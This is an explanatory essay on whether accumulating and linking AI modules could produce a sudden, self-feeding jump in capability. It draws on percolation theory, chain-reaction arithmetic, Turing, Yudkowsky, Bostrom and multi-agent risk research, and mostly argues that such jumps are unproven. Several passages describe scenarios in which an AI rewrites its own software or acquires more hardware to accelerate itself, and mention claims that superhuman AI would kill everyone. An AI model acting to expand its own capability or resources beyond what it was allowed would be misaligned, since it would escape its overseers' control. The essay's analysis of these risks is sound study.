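# Could accumulating AI modules set off a sudden, self-feeding jump in capability?

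## What would it mean for AI modules to reach a critical point?

AI products increasingly consist of several parts working together. A company that automates its bookkeeping may use one model to read scanned invoices, a second to match them to orders and a third to post the payments. Some researchers have suggested that as firms build and link more such parts, the collection could pass a critical point, a number of parts or degree of connection beyond which their joint ability rises abruptly and the rise then feeds on itself. Nobody has shown such a transition in AI systems, and no accepted theory gives the level at which one would occur. The suggestion can still be examined as separate claims, some better supported than others.

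### The terms

A module is any AI component that does a job and can connect to others. It may be a model, a tool such as a search engine, or a stored skill, meaning instructions or code that a system keeps for reuse. An agent is an AI model that takes actions over many steps towards a goal, usually with tools. For example, an agent booking a trip searches for flights, compares prices and fills in the forms. Several agents that exchange messages or divide a task make up a multi-agent system. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) described such systems as rare and most existing ones as tightly controlled, giving automated warehouses as an example. A year later, that description was dated. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) reports that Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened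 in January 2026, has registered 1.6 million of them.

A phase transition is a change in the state of a whole system when some quantity passes a particular value, called the critical point. For example, water stays liquid as it cools from 5 °C to 1 °C, but turns to ice when it cools a little further. Physicists use "critical point" more narrowly, but the loose sense is the usual one in discussions of AI. A system is subcritical below the critical point and supercritical above it. In a discontinuous transition, the affected quantity jumps. In a continuous transition, it changes without a gap, though the change can be steep. Iron, for example, becomes magnetic when it cools below about 770 °C, and its magnetisation grows continuously from zero. People call both kinds of transition "sudden", so a claim that a change will be sudden could mean either.

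The definition doesn't require the new state to be better. Hammond and colleagues list phase transitions among the dangers of multi-agent systems because a small change, such as the arrival of new agents, can abruptly alter how the whole system behaves. They cite work on learning agents in games, where changing the single setting that controls how much the agents explore can create or destroy stable outcomes and leave the agents performing far worse.

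In a cascade, a change in one part triggers changes in others, which trigger more. For example, a late train holds up the two behind it, and each of those holds up others. The delay may die out after three trains or spread across the country, depending largely on how many further delays each delay causes. The idea of a critical point for minds and machines began with that number.

### Turing's atomic pile

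Near the end of *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) returned to an objection he credited to Ada Lovelace, that a machine can do only what people tell it to do. On that view, a machine responds to an idea put into it and then goes quiet, like a piano string struck by a hammer. Turing also compared the machine to an atomic pile, an early form of nuclear reactor. A neutron that enters a small pile from outside causes a disturbance that dies away. In a large enough pile, the disturbance keeps growing until it destroys the pile.

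Turing thought that most human minds are subcritical, meaning that an idea presented to one produces, on average, less than one idea in reply. A smallish proportion are supercritical, and in these an idea may grow into a whole theory of secondary, tertiary and more remote ideas. He judged animal minds to be very definitely subcritical. He then asked, "Can a machine be made to be supercritical?"

Turing did not answer the question, and he said the passage did not claim to be a convincing argument. The passage is also narrower than later writers' readings of it. It concerns ideas inside one mind, and does not discuss a machine that improves itself or many machines joined together. Later work extended the idea to networks. For instance, Huberman and Hogg predicted, in Shrager's summary (1987), that adding links to a large network could bring sudden explosive growth in how far activity reaches.

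### The arithmetic of a chain reaction

Let k be the multiplication factor, the average number of further events that one event triggers. A single starting event leads on average to k events in the first generation, k² in the second and kⁿ in the nth. If k is below 1, the expected total, with the starting event included, is

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k).

| k | Expected events in the tenth generation | Expected total |
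|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 100 |
| 1.1 | 2.6 | no limit |
| 2 | 1,024 | no limit |

Raising k from 0.5 to 0.9 adds eight events to the total, while the much smaller step from 0.9 to 0.99 adds ninety. Above 1 the total has no limit, and a cascade that doesn't die out early keeps growing until it runs out of uranium, agents that have not yet received the message, or computing power.

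These are averages, and individual cascades vary. If each event triggers two others on average, and the actual number follows a Poisson distribution (the standard model for independent chance events), about one cascade in five still dies out, most of them within the first few steps. A single cascade dying out therefore does not establish that k is below 1.

The best-known example is the first human-made reactor to go critical, which Enrico Fermi's team built in a squash court at the University of Chicago in 1942. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, brought it into the discussion of AI. His *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) recounts that Fermi calculated the pile would become critical between its 56th and 57th layers. With layer 57 in place, the team drew out a neutron-absorbing control rod step by step. At each step the neutron count rose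 and then levelled off, because a subcritical pile that s stray neutrons enter in each generation settles at a level of s/(1 − k), which rises with k but stays finite. At 3:25 in the afternoon Fermi ordered the rod out by another twelve inches and predicted that the count would climb without levelling off. It did, and he let the reactor run for 28 minutes.

At that last setting, k was 1.0006, which produces growth with no natural end. Yudkowsky compares this with a k of 0.9994, only 0.0012 lower, at which one neutron leads to about 1,667 events in all before the reaction dies out.

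The multiplication factor k measures growth per generation, so the speed of a reaction also depends on how long a generation lasts. At a k of 1.0006, a reaction takes about 1,155 generations to double. According to Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Fermi's pile doubled every two minutes at this k because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerge only after a delay. Without those delayed neutrons, k would have been 0.9946. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced a k of 1.0006, the pile would have doubled every tenth of a second, which is 1,200 times as fast. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) likewise argues that when AI systems help build their successors, the time each round takes matters as much as the gain from it, and that many models omit this time.

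### What the comparison can bear

In a 2013 report, Yudkowsky asks whether one AI trying to improve itself, or "a global population of AIs" doing so, could go critical, and sketches three answers.

In the case he calls a fizzle, k is well below 1 because returns to thinking shrink quickly. If an AI that spends w units of work on itself gains only log(w), then a million units bring a gain of about 14 (with natural logarithms), and reinvesting those 14 adds roughly 0.00001 more. In the combustion case, k is slightly above 1, as it arguably has been for the world economy over many decades, and AI raises the growth rate gradually. In the explosion case, k is far above 1 and generations are short. An AI rewrites its own software or acquires more hardware, and can use the improvement at once. "Intelligence explosion" usually refers to this last case, in which AI's own work on AI drives accelerating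 growth in AI capability.

A footnote in the report says that Yudkowsky intends no argument by analogy. The disclaimer is needed because physicists can count identical neutrons, while software improvements differ from one another, since nobody can apply the same improvement to the same line of code twice. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* acknowledges this and proposes considering only the average number of improvements that each improvement triggers. That definition is reasonable, but measuring the average would require a common unit to determine how many events a faster chip or a better training method counts as.

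The essay was part of Yudkowsky's debate with the economist Robin Hanson, which was later collected in a book. One of its first readers objected in the comments that Fermi had a tested model and made a precise prediction from it. The Fermi story shows that a repeating process can produce a break, which Hanson could accept, but it doesn't change the probability of such a break in AI. Another reader, who defended the essay, granted that Yudkowsky had not yet produced a model that would put numbers on his prediction. The objection seems right. Yudkowsky himself wrote in 2013 that nobody understands the space of possible thinking machines as well as Fermi understood uranium, so predictions as exact as Fermi's aren't possible. The reactor analogy suggests a quantity to look for but gives no reason to expect any particular value.

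Turing and Yudkowsky compared minds to a single pile that goes from nearly inert to violently reactive as material accumulates. The history of explosives is not evidence about that kind of change, although nuclear weapons were also an abrupt advance. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, notes that in 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT, and that by 1945 the best was 4,500 times as potent. That jump came from switching from chemical to nuclear energy, two sources with nothing in between, and Grace sees no obvious counterpart in AI.

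### Four propositions

Recent writers have extended the idea from single minds to populations of agents. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* that general intelligence might first appear as a patchwork, in a network of agents none of which has it alone, and that the change could be gradual or "rapid and sudden". *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) expects the next leap to be "plural, social". *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that collective intelligence may scale with the number of agents and the density of their interaction, given enough computing power. But such scaling could be smooth, with no jump at any particular number of agents or density of interaction.

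Statements of this kind tend to run together four propositions, which the later sections test in turn:

1. As modules and links accumulate, the network becomes connected suddenly.
2. Connection raises the capability of the whole sharply.
3. Changes in one module spread to others.
4. Gains in capability produce further gains.

Each of them could be true while the others are false. Connection, for example, describes only which modules can reach which others. *Superminds Test* (2026) defines collective intelligence as a group result better than the best member could achieve alone, and notes that agents that never read each other's outputs are equivalent to the same number of separate agents, however capable each is. A million agents could all be linked and still do nothing that the best of them could not do alone.

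Capability could also jump while the number of modules and links stays the same. Tomašev and colleagues think a sudden change might come from a better orchestrator, the component that decides which agent gets which task. *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026) presents a theoretical model with a similar result, in which better routing and less noise between agents can carry a group across a transition without any single agent changing. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, from If Anyone Builds It, describes a threshold that could lie inside one AI, where several faculties must each be good enough before the whole system works. Evidence for any of these would support the second proposition but would not bear on the first.

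Hammond and colleagues describe a real case in which behaviour spread without any gain in capability. On 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost about a trillion dollars in 15 minutes while high-frequency trading programs reacted to the market and to one another. Later studies concluded that the programs contributed to the crash but did not cause it. None of the programs became better at trading during those 15 minutes. Errors and rumours can travel along the same links as useful improvements, so counting how many agents change their behaviour after one agent does gives a multiplication factor for behaviour, not for improvements. The factor for behaviour can be well above 1 while the factor for improvements is close to zero.

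A single AI that rewrites its own software would satisfy the fourth proposition, without any network. Most public talk of thresholds concerns this proposition. *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) places the critical point where AI becomes better than top human engineers at improving AI. In Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), leading developers say that AI has reached a threshold of self-accelerating progress. Even if they are right, that would not show that linking modules contributed.

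The weak form of the fourth proposition, that gains produce further gains, is nearly always true. If the bookkeeping modules save a firm enough money to buy another module, and each purchase leads to savings half as large as the one before, then k is 0.5 and the total savings are twice the first. For a self-feeding jump, k must rise above 1 and stay there even as the easy improvements run out.

The full claim is true only if all four propositions are true of the same system at about the same time. Each may have its own critical value, or none, and there is no evident reason for the values to coincide. For example, agents might all be able to reach one another years before anyone builds an orchestrator that uses them well. The network would then have passed its critical point with no visible change in what it could do.

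## How can a growing network change suddenly?

The first of the four propositions has the oldest and firmest theory behind it. Mathematicians have known since about 1960 that a network can go from scattered fragments to one large connected piece as the number of links grows through a narrow range. The simplest case is a network whose links form at random. Nobody connects AI modules that way, but most claims about a critical level of connectivity are based on this case, and it can be worked through on a pocket calculator.

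### A network with random links

An Erdős–Rényi random graph, named after the mathematicians Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi, starts as n nodes with no links. It grows one link at a time, each between two random nodes. After m links, the mean number of links per node is c = 2m/n, because each link has two ends.

The first links make pairs and short chains. At some point a giant component forms, meaning a connected cluster that contains a fixed share of all nodes however large the network is. Let S be that share. A node lies outside the giant component only if none of its links leads into it. In a random graph the number of links per node follows a Poisson distribution with mean c, so the number leading into the giant component has mean cS, and the probability that there are none is e^(−cS). That probability must equal 1 − S, which gives

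S = 1 − e^(−cS).

Son, Bizhani and colleagues (2011) derive the same equation in *Percolation Theory on Interdependent Networks Based on Epidemic Spreading* by working out how likely a node is to catch an infection that spreads along every link.

S = 0 solves the equation at any c, and it is the only solution up to c = 1. Above c = 1, a second solution appears, which is the giant component's actual share.

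| Mean links per node (c) | Links among a million modules | Share in the giant component (S) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 450,000 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 550,000 | 0.18 |
| 1.5 | 750,000 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 1,000,000 | 0.80 |

The threshold lies at 1 for the same reason that k = 1 is critical in a chain reaction. Following links outward from one node leads to an average of c further links at each new node. If c is below 1, the search ends after reaching an average of 1/(1 − c) nodes. A million modules with 450,000 links have c = 0.9, so the average module belongs to a cluster of about ten. Another 100,000 links raise c to 1.1 and join about 176,000 modules into a single cluster.

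That is a large change for a modest number of links, but the share doesn't jump. When c is slightly above 1, the equation reduces to S ≈ 2(c − 1), so the share is about 2% at c = 1.01 and 0.2% at c = 1.001. It rises steeply but continuously, as magnetism does in cooling iron.

### Huberman and Hogg's prediction

In 1987, Bernardo Huberman and Tad Hogg of the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center applied this kind of reasoning to the AI of their time in *Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Systems*. That AI included production systems, which are collections of if–then rules where one rule's output can trigger another, and semantic nets, where concepts such as "canary" and "bird" are nodes and their relations are links. It also included spreading activation, which finds related items in such a net by spreading activity outward from a starting concept. Huberman and Hogg predicted that large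 systems of these kinds would change abruptly from disjointed parts into a coherent structure once their connectivity passed a critical value.

They expected explosive growth in the "event horizon", the range in space and time over which activity at one node affects others. Luu (2017), in *Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence*, sets out the simplest version of their model, which uses the arithmetic of a chain reaction with z in place of k. The tree of processes that grows from a single one therefore has a mean size of 1/(1 − z). "Explosive" describes how steeply that size responds to a small change in z. It does not mean that the system gives better answers or improves itself.

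The mean size becomes infinite at z = 1 only if the tree can grow forever. If it stops after d generations, its mean size is 1 + z + z² + … + z^(d−1). With a hundred generations, moving z from 0.9 to 1 and then to 1.1 raises the mean size from 10 to 100 to about 138,000. With ten generations, as in an AI workflow with ten hand-offs, the same steps raise it from 6.5 to 10 to 16, which is too gradual for a critical point to be noticeable.

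Hogg and Huberman tested the prediction with Jeff Shrager in *Observation of Phase Transitions in Spreading Activation Networks* (1987). In their model, each node loses a fraction γ of its activity at every step and sends its neighbours an amount equal to α times its activity. One node receives a constant input from outside. If α is smaller than γ, the activity settles. With γ = 0.6 and α = 0.4, for example, an input of one unit per step leads to a total of 1/(0.6 − 0.4) = 5 units, provided the source has a link. If α is larger than γ, the activity keeps growing, but it spreads far only if the mean number of links exceeds 1. Below 1, it stays inside a small cluster around the source.

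They ran the model on random networks of 100 nodes, with 25 trials per experiment. As they raised the number of links from 20 to 100, the share of active nodes increased smoothly, as they had expected for such a small network. The relative variation between trials peaked near 50 links, where each node has one link on average and the theory places the transition. When they raised α/γ instead, total activity rose sharply at a ratio of 1, again as the theory predicts.

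The tests confirm the theory's calculations, but only on networks built to match its assumptions. None of the runs tested whether the network could answer a question, so they could not show that wider activation helps. It might well make a memory model worse, because spreading activation is meant to pick out the items most closely related to the starting point. A search for "canary" that activates every concept in the network fails to do this.

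### The dispute over explosive percolation

Percolation theory is the study of when networks become connected, and for a few years it seemed to contain a true jump. At a workshop in 2000, Dimitris Achlioptas asked whether adding a small amount of choice could shift the threshold of the random graph. At each step, two possible links are drawn at random, and a rule determines which one to add. The "product rule" multiplies the sizes of the two clusters that each link would join, and adds the link with the smaller product. This slows the growth of large clusters, so many medium-sized ones build up and eventually merge quickly.

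In 2009, Achlioptas, D'Souza and Spencer claimed in *Explosive percolation in random networks*, based on simulations, that such a rule makes the transition discontinuous. As Riordan and Warnke (2011) restate the conjecture in *Achlioptas process phase transitions are continuous*, the largest cluster would grow from at most √n nodes to at least n/2 while the rule adds at most 2n^(2/3) links. In a network of a million nodes, it would grow from 1,000 nodes to 500,000 within 20,000 links. In larger networks those links become a vanishing share of the total, so the change would count as a jump. Friedman and Nishimura (2010) drew the worrying conclusion in *Explosive Percolation in Social and Physical Networks* that giant clusters could appear "(essentially) without warning".

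According to *Explosive percolation in graphs* (2011), researchers soon found features of a continuous transition in the simulations, such as cluster sizes that follow a power law at the threshold. A group of physicists then announced that the transition was continuous, but Riordan and Warnke object that the group's argument assumed continuity from the start. Their own proof of continuity covers the product rule and every other rule that chooses between two random links.

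The proof works by contradiction. Suppose the largest cluster jumped to some fixed share of the nodes. Shortly before the jump, with a small multiple of n/k links still to be added, many of those nodes must already belong to clusters of at least k nodes, because so few links could not join them all from smaller clusters. If clusters of at least k nodes hold a fixed share of the nodes, both links in a randomly offered pair will regularly run between them. One of the two must then be added, and a giant component forms after roughly n/k more links.

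Such clusters also cannot disappear quickly. A new link has only about a k/n chance of touching a given cluster of size k, so a fair fraction of these clusters survive until the threshold. Any range of sizes that held a sizeable share of the nodes before the threshold therefore still holds some at the threshold. Those remaining shares cannot add up to more than 1, so only a limited number of size ranges can ever have held a sizeable share. When k is large enough, almost no nodes can lie in clusters between k and 1,000k in size. The nodes that would take part in the jump must then be in clusters larger than 1,000k, which would have merged about a thousand times sooner than the supposed jump allows.

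Riordan and Warnke thus settled what happens as n goes to infinity, a question on which simulations had misled experienced researchers. Their result matters less for finite networks, because a continuous curve can be steep enough to look like a jump at any real-world size. In a companion article in *Science*, however, Riordan and Warnke (2011) note that a true jump is still possible when the number of nodes compared at each step may grow with the network. *Recent advances in percolation theory and its applications* (2015) also reports that certain related rules produce real jumps arbitrarily close to the threshold, even though the onset is continuous.

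### When one contact is not enough

In all these networks, a single link is enough to join a node to a cluster, but adopting a new practice often takes more than one link. For example, an agent might switch to a new message format only when a sizable share of the agents it works with already use it.

Watts (2002), in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, gives every node such a threshold. A node switches on when at least a fraction φ of its neighbours are on, and it stays on. If a cascade starts from one node in a large network, each of that node's neighbours at first has only one active neighbour, so only those with at most 1/φ neighbours switch on. Watts calls these nodes vulnerable. He argues that a cascade can cover a fixed share of the network only if the vulnerable nodes form a giant component among themselves. The question of how a cascade spreads over time then becomes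 a question about connectivity, as in the random graph.

For φ = 0.2, where nodes with up to five neighbours are vulnerable, Watts's condition allows large cascades when the mean number of links per node is between about 1.02 and 5.8. Below that range the network is too fragmented, and above it most nodes have too many neighbours for a single one to change their state. Simulations on networks of 10,000 nodes showed a very similar range.

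Near the lower limit, cascades come in all sizes, and the best-connected nodes are by far the most likely to start a large one. Near the upper limit, nearly all cascades stop right away, but the rare exception spreads through almost the whole network, and the best-connected nodes have lost most of that advantage. Such a network can absorb many small shocks and then succumb to one that looks just like the others. Past the upper limit, further links protect the network against small shocks, which counts against the idea that accumulating links must eventually set something off.

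Watts's nodes respond to the share of their neighbours that are active. Iacopini, Petri and colleagues (2018), in *Simplicial models of social contagion*, add influence that only a group can exert. In a conversation between three people, two who have adopted a habit may persuade the third in a way that neither could alone. Adopters also give the habit up at a constant rate. Let λ be the number of people one adopter would persuade through separate contacts before giving up, if nobody else had adopted yet. It is the multiplication factor for a lone adopter. Let λ_Δ be the corresponding strength of group influence. When gains and losses balance, the share of adopters ρ is either zero or a solution of

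(1 − ρ)(λ + λ_Δρ) = 1.

With λ_Δ = 0.8, the share of adopters rises continuously from zero once λ passes 1. When λ_Δ is above 1, the transition is a jump, which *Social contagion on higher-order structures* (2021) places at λ = 2√λ_Δ − λ_Δ. For λ_Δ = 2.5, a stable state with adopters first becomes possible at λ = 0.66, where their share is already 37%.

Whether the population reaches that state depends on how many people have the habit at the start. At λ = 0.8 and λ_Δ = 2.5, the habit dies out if fewer than about 15% start with it, but if more do, the share settles at about 53%. Iacopini and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated the process on records of face-to-face contact in a workplace, a conference, a hospital and a high school. The change was smooth at λ_Δ = 0.8 and abrupt at 2. A later review, *Contagion dynamics on higher-order networks* (2024), adds that a continuous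 transition requires enough one-to-one links, so a network that works mainly through groups may have no gradual onset.

This result makes the multiplication factor harder to measure. At λ = 0.8, a lone adopter persuades fewer than one other person on average, so an experimenter who introduced adopters one at a time would conclude that the network was subcritical. But the habit would sustain itself if a fifth of the population took it up together, because each adopter's influence depends on how many other adopters there are.

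### Networks that depend on each other

On 28 September 2003 Italy had its worst blackout in more than twenty years. A failure in the power grid cut electricity to a computer network that controlled the grid's substations, so more of the grid failed. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models this kind of event with two random networks in which every node depends on a partner in the other network. A node works only if it and its partner each belong to the giant component of their own network.

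Since both conditions must hold, the working share is the product of two factors like the one for a single network. Son and colleagues write it as

S = (1 − e^(−cS))².

The square makes the transition abrupt. The only solution is S = 0 until c reaches 2.455, where a solution of 0.51 appears. At c = 2.4, a single random network has 88% of its nodes in the giant component, while the interdependent pair has no working giant component. At c = 2.5, the giant component contains 89% of the nodes in the single network and 62% in the interdependent pair.

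Buldyrev and colleagues studied what happens to networks as nodes fail. By the formulas in *Percolation on complex networks* (2021), a single random network with four links per node keeps a giant component until 75% of its nodes have failed at random, while two interdependent networks of this kind collapse when 39% have failed. Just before that point, 31% of the nodes still work, and just after it, almost none do. *Simultaneous first and second order percolation transitions in interdependent networks* (2012) describes a long plateau near the critical point, during which failures continue from round to round before the system collapses.

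The model makes an abrupt loss of function likely, which is one of the dangers Hammond and colleagues had in mind, but it gives no mechanism for an abrupt gain. S = 0 remains a solution however many links there are. If no nodes work, each one needs its partner to work first, so adding links does not start them.

Even the collapse is sudden only under particular conditions. Son and colleagues show that when both networks have equal numbers of links, the collapse is abrupt only if more than a third of the nodes depend on a partner. Otherwise, the working share shrinks continuously to zero. They also find that the jump generally disappears when the two networks resemble each other or are laid out in physical space, as power grids are. Their equations assume that dependence is mutual, but when a thousand agents run on one cloud provider, the dependence goes only one way. If the provider fails,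 all the agents stop in a single step, without failures passing back and forth.

### Links between AI modules

Engineers choose which modules to connect, which removes the random graph's threshold. Suppose one orchestrator sends tasks to 999,999 other modules. Every module is connected using 999,999 links, so each module has just under two on average. The same number of random links would join only about 80% of the modules into one network. Every module was also connected at each earlier stage, whether the orchestrator had ten modules or ten thousand, so the network never passed a critical value.

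Design can also create jumps that random growth cannot. Two firms might each run a fully connected network of half a million agents and, for security, allow no link between them. One new link would double the largest cluster. Riordan and Warnke proved that two giant components almost never exist side by side when a rule picks between two random links, but people can keep two networks apart on purpose. A contract or a software update could therefore cause a real discontinuity in connectivity. Random network theory cannot predict the timing, which depends on a business decision.

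Links between AI modules also carry errors, so a path between two modules may exist long before it is useful. Suppose that each hand-off preserves the important content 95% of the time and that nobody corrects mistakes. In a random network of n modules with c links each on average, two connected modules are typically about ln(n)/ln(c) links apart. With a million modules and two links each, that distance is about 20 links, and a message arrives intact about 36% of the time. With ten links each, the distance falls to six and the success rate rises to 74%, but the network needs five times as many links. The success rate could be higher if modules check what they receive, or lower if they share the same blind spots.

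Each link also uses computing power, because a module has to process what it receives. If 1,000 agents all read one another's output, each round involves 999,000 readings. Watts makes a similar point about people, whose networks stay sparse because building relationships and gathering information take resources. An engineer has reason to stop adding links when the next one would not be useful enough to justify the computing power, and that may happen well below a critical value or well above it.

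Even if a network met every assumption, the second proposition would remain open, because S, ρ and cascade size measure reach rather than ability, and one can rise while the other falls. Luu describes a program that searches a tree for one solution, using a rule of thumb to discard wrong branches. If each point has five branches and the rule lets through 18% of the wrong ones, z is 0.9 and the program examines about 4.6 points per level of the tree. If the rule lets through more than 20%, z passes 1 and the work grows exponentially with the depth of the tree, so the program reaches far more of the tree but takes far longer to find the solution.

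## Why might one more component greatly raise what the whole can do?

Linking two modules makes them more capable only if one supplies something the other lacks. At the firm that automates its bookkeeping, one module reads the invoices and another matches them to orders, but a clerk still has to post the payments. Adding a third module to post them, even if it is the simplest of the three, lets the whole job run without a person.

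The case for a jump generalises from examples like this. Few of its proponents have measured anything, so it rests mostly on argument. Simple arithmetic shows what has to be true for the argument to work.

### Tasks that need several functions

Suppose every task needs ten different functions, such as reading a document, searching a database and checking a sum. Each function is available with probability q, independently of the others. The system can then do a share q¹⁰ of the tasks.

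| q | Tasks that need one function | Tasks that need three | Tasks that need ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 80% | 51% | 11% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 73% | 35% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 86% | 60% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 97% | 90% |

As q rises from 0.8 to 0.99, the share of feasible ten-function tasks grows more than eightfold, while the share of one-function tasks grows by less than a quarter. The curve has no critical point, because raising q by 1% from any value raises the share of feasible ten-function tasks by about 10%. Someone who counted only finished ten-function tasks might still conclude that the system's capability had suddenly jumped, although each part had improved modestly.

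The steepness also depends on the functions failing independently. If all ten modules run on the same underlying model and fail on the same documents, the share of feasible tasks is q. At q = 0.8, the system can then do 80% of the tasks, compared with 11% if the failures were independent, so it has much less left to gain.

A true jump needs a different arrangement, in which only one function is missing and the others already work. If every task needs all ten functions and nine work perfectly, the system can do none of the tasks until the tenth is added, and then it can do all of them. More generally, when every other function is in place, the last one adds exactly the share of tasks that need it. If there are 20 functions and each task needs a random five of them, a system with ten functions can do 1.6% of the tasks, one with 15 can do 19%, and one with 19 can do 75%. The twentieth function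 adds the remaining 25%, which are the tasks that need it.

The last module must also work reliably when it arrives. If its first version works one time in ten, the system can complete one task in ten, and that share rises as later versions improve. The module must also do a job that nothing else is already doing. In the bookkeeping firm, a clerk was already posting the payments, so the third module made the work cheaper and faster but didn't enable the firm to do anything new. Tomašev and colleagues allow for people supplying the narrow skills that a network of agents lacks. A module that greatly expands what AI can do alone may therefore add little to what AI and people can do together.

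The same multiplication can also hold a system back. If nine functions work perfectly and the tenth works half the time, the system will fail at half of its tasks, however many modules the firm adds elsewhere. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that a single bottleneck could halt an intelligence explosion. If the last piece matters enormously because the functions are complementary, then one missing piece can also delay the whole system's progress for a long time.

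### The missing piece

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue for this kind of jump in the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It by comparing humans with chimpanzees. A human brain is three or four times as large as a chimpanzee's but has the same main parts, with some differences in wiring. It has no extra module for engineering, and it reached its present size in small steps, yet only humans have travelled to the Moon. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that human ancestors probably crossed at least one threshold, perhaps when the last of several faculties became good enough.

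An AI might likewise have most of what it needs but lack, for example, long-term memory or the ability to keep learning after its training. Once developers supplied the missing part, something might "click". According to the supplement, a dozen different factors could be the missing piece, and nobody can say how far AI is from any threshold. Yudkowsky and Soares add that their main argument, that superhuman AI would kill everyone, does not depend on such a threshold.

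The gap between humans and chimpanzees is real, but it is a single case with more than one explanation. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* stresses that language lets knowledge build up over generations, so nobody has to work it all out again. On this account, a slightly better brain could bring a small gain at first and an enormous one over thousands of years. AI models start with much of that accumulated knowledge because they learn from human writing. The supplement itself grants that language and science may therefore not act as thresholds for AI.

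But accumulated culture is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2014) points out that many distinctively human abilities are highly developed even in small, isolated bands of hunter-gatherers, while ants lack these abilities despite living in large, well-ordered societies. Something in the individual brain matters too, so there could be a threshold there, though this evidence doesn't show that one exists.

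*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* takes the stronger position that any system without general intelligence lacks truly transformative abilities and is fundamentally lesser than one that has it. If so, every important task would need general intelligence, and adding it would produce a jump. But a property can be either present or absent and still depend on things that change gradually. A bridge either reaches the far bank or doesn't, but its builders extend it a metre at a time, so anyone watching can estimate when it will open.

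By contrast, *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) concludes that no single innovation will produce general intelligence. It lists 23 constraints on general intelligence and argues that none of them reduces to another. This is a good argument against the view that AI lacks only one thing today. It does not rule out a later jump, because if all 23 are necessary, meeting the last one would complete a system that already met the other 22. The long list does make it less likely that 22 constraints will be fully met while one is entirely unmet. Progress on many constraints at once would look more like the steep climb in the table above than a jump.

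Bostrom suggests that a jump might still happen if one key insight eludes programmers for a long time while everything else advances. Its discovery might then take AI from below human level to far above it with no stage in between. Thorstad replies that this is possible, but that Bostrom gives no evidence that it is likely. A commenter in a reading group on the book, *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, adds that late insights seldom seem to matter on a large scale and that one could make Bostrom's argument about any project. The commenter offers no count of such cases, so this objection also lacks evidence. Still, those who predict a jump have to show why AI should be an exception, and Bostrom's example does not.

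Bostrom also imagined a system that reads as well as a ten-year-old, but at the speed of a machine. Within weeks it would master the contents of the Library of Congress and become at least weakly superintelligent. Another member of the reading group asked why such a system would not have read most of the internet before reaching that level. Developers have since trained language models on enormous amounts of text while the models were still weak, so that text was no longer available to set off a jump once the models could read well. The same may happen with other missing components, since developers have every reason to try a promising one as soon as it is useful at all.

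### Bostrom's two subsystems

Bostrom also describes a case that doesn't depend on a missing insight. He treats a system's rate of improvement as the skilled effort that goes into improving it divided by its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. He then imagines an AI with two subsystems, one containing techniques for particular kinds of problem and the other reasoning about problems in general. As long as the second subsystem's answers are always worse than the first's, it contributes nothing to the AI's performance.

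Suppose the specialised subsystem scores 60 on some test and has stopped improving, while the general one scores 10 and gains 10 points a month. If the AI as a whole scores whatever its better subsystem scores, it stays at 60 for five months, then reaches 70 in the sixth month and 100 in the ninth. The developers put in the same effort throughout, but they seem to achieve nothing for the first five months.

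In this example, the AI's rate of improvement changes abruptly, from zero to 10 points a month, but its score never jumps. The change would surprise only those who test the AI as a whole. A developer who tested the general subsystem separately would see it gain 10 points every month and could predict when it would overtake. As a comment in the reading group puts it, the example shows how low recalcitrance could be mistaken for high recalcitrance, but not how low recalcitrance would come about.

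Even the abrupt change of pace depends on one subsystem being worse than the other at everything. Suppose instead that the general subsystem's 10 points come from problems the specialised one cannot solve, and that the AI can tell which answer to trust. The AI would then score 70 from the first day, and its overall score would rise as the general subsystem improved, so that progress would be visible early.

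The case applies well to markets for AI modules. A firm will keep its old invoice software until a new agent does the job better, and if many firms use the same software, many may switch in the same month. Each switches when the new agent is only slightly better, so the immediate gain is small. The number of agents at work would surge without a matching surge in what firms can do. Faster improvement might follow if the new agents keep getting better, since the old software had stopped improving.

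### Patchwork AGI

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind apply the idea of complementary parts to whole networks. Their example is a financial report that no single agent can produce. An orchestrator assigns one agent to search for market news and company filings. Another agent extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings, and a third writes and runs code to analyse the trends. The orchestrator combines the results into a summary. A network that combined skills this way across enough kinds of task would be a patchwork AGI.

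The hypothesis needs a reason why specialised agents would persist alongside powerful general models, and Tomašev and colleagues give an economic one. The most advanced models cost too much for most tasks, so businesses choose cheaper models that are good enough. Developers also surround a model with instructions and code that suit it to one field, often making it less suited to others. These agents differ in their skills and tools, so they have something to gain from one another.

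Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, offer a mathematical argument for specialists. A single model, they argue, has to settle on one compromise between tasks that pull it in different directions. They compare such a model with K specialists and a router that sends each problem to the right one. If describing the inputs of all the tasks together takes D dimensions, and describing those of the hardest single task takes d, the specialists' error divided by the single model's error is roughly

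K × N^(1/D − 1/d),

where N is the number of training examples. For ten specialists with D = 20 and d = 5, the specialists' error is about 26% higher than the single model's at a million examples and about 55% lower at a billion.

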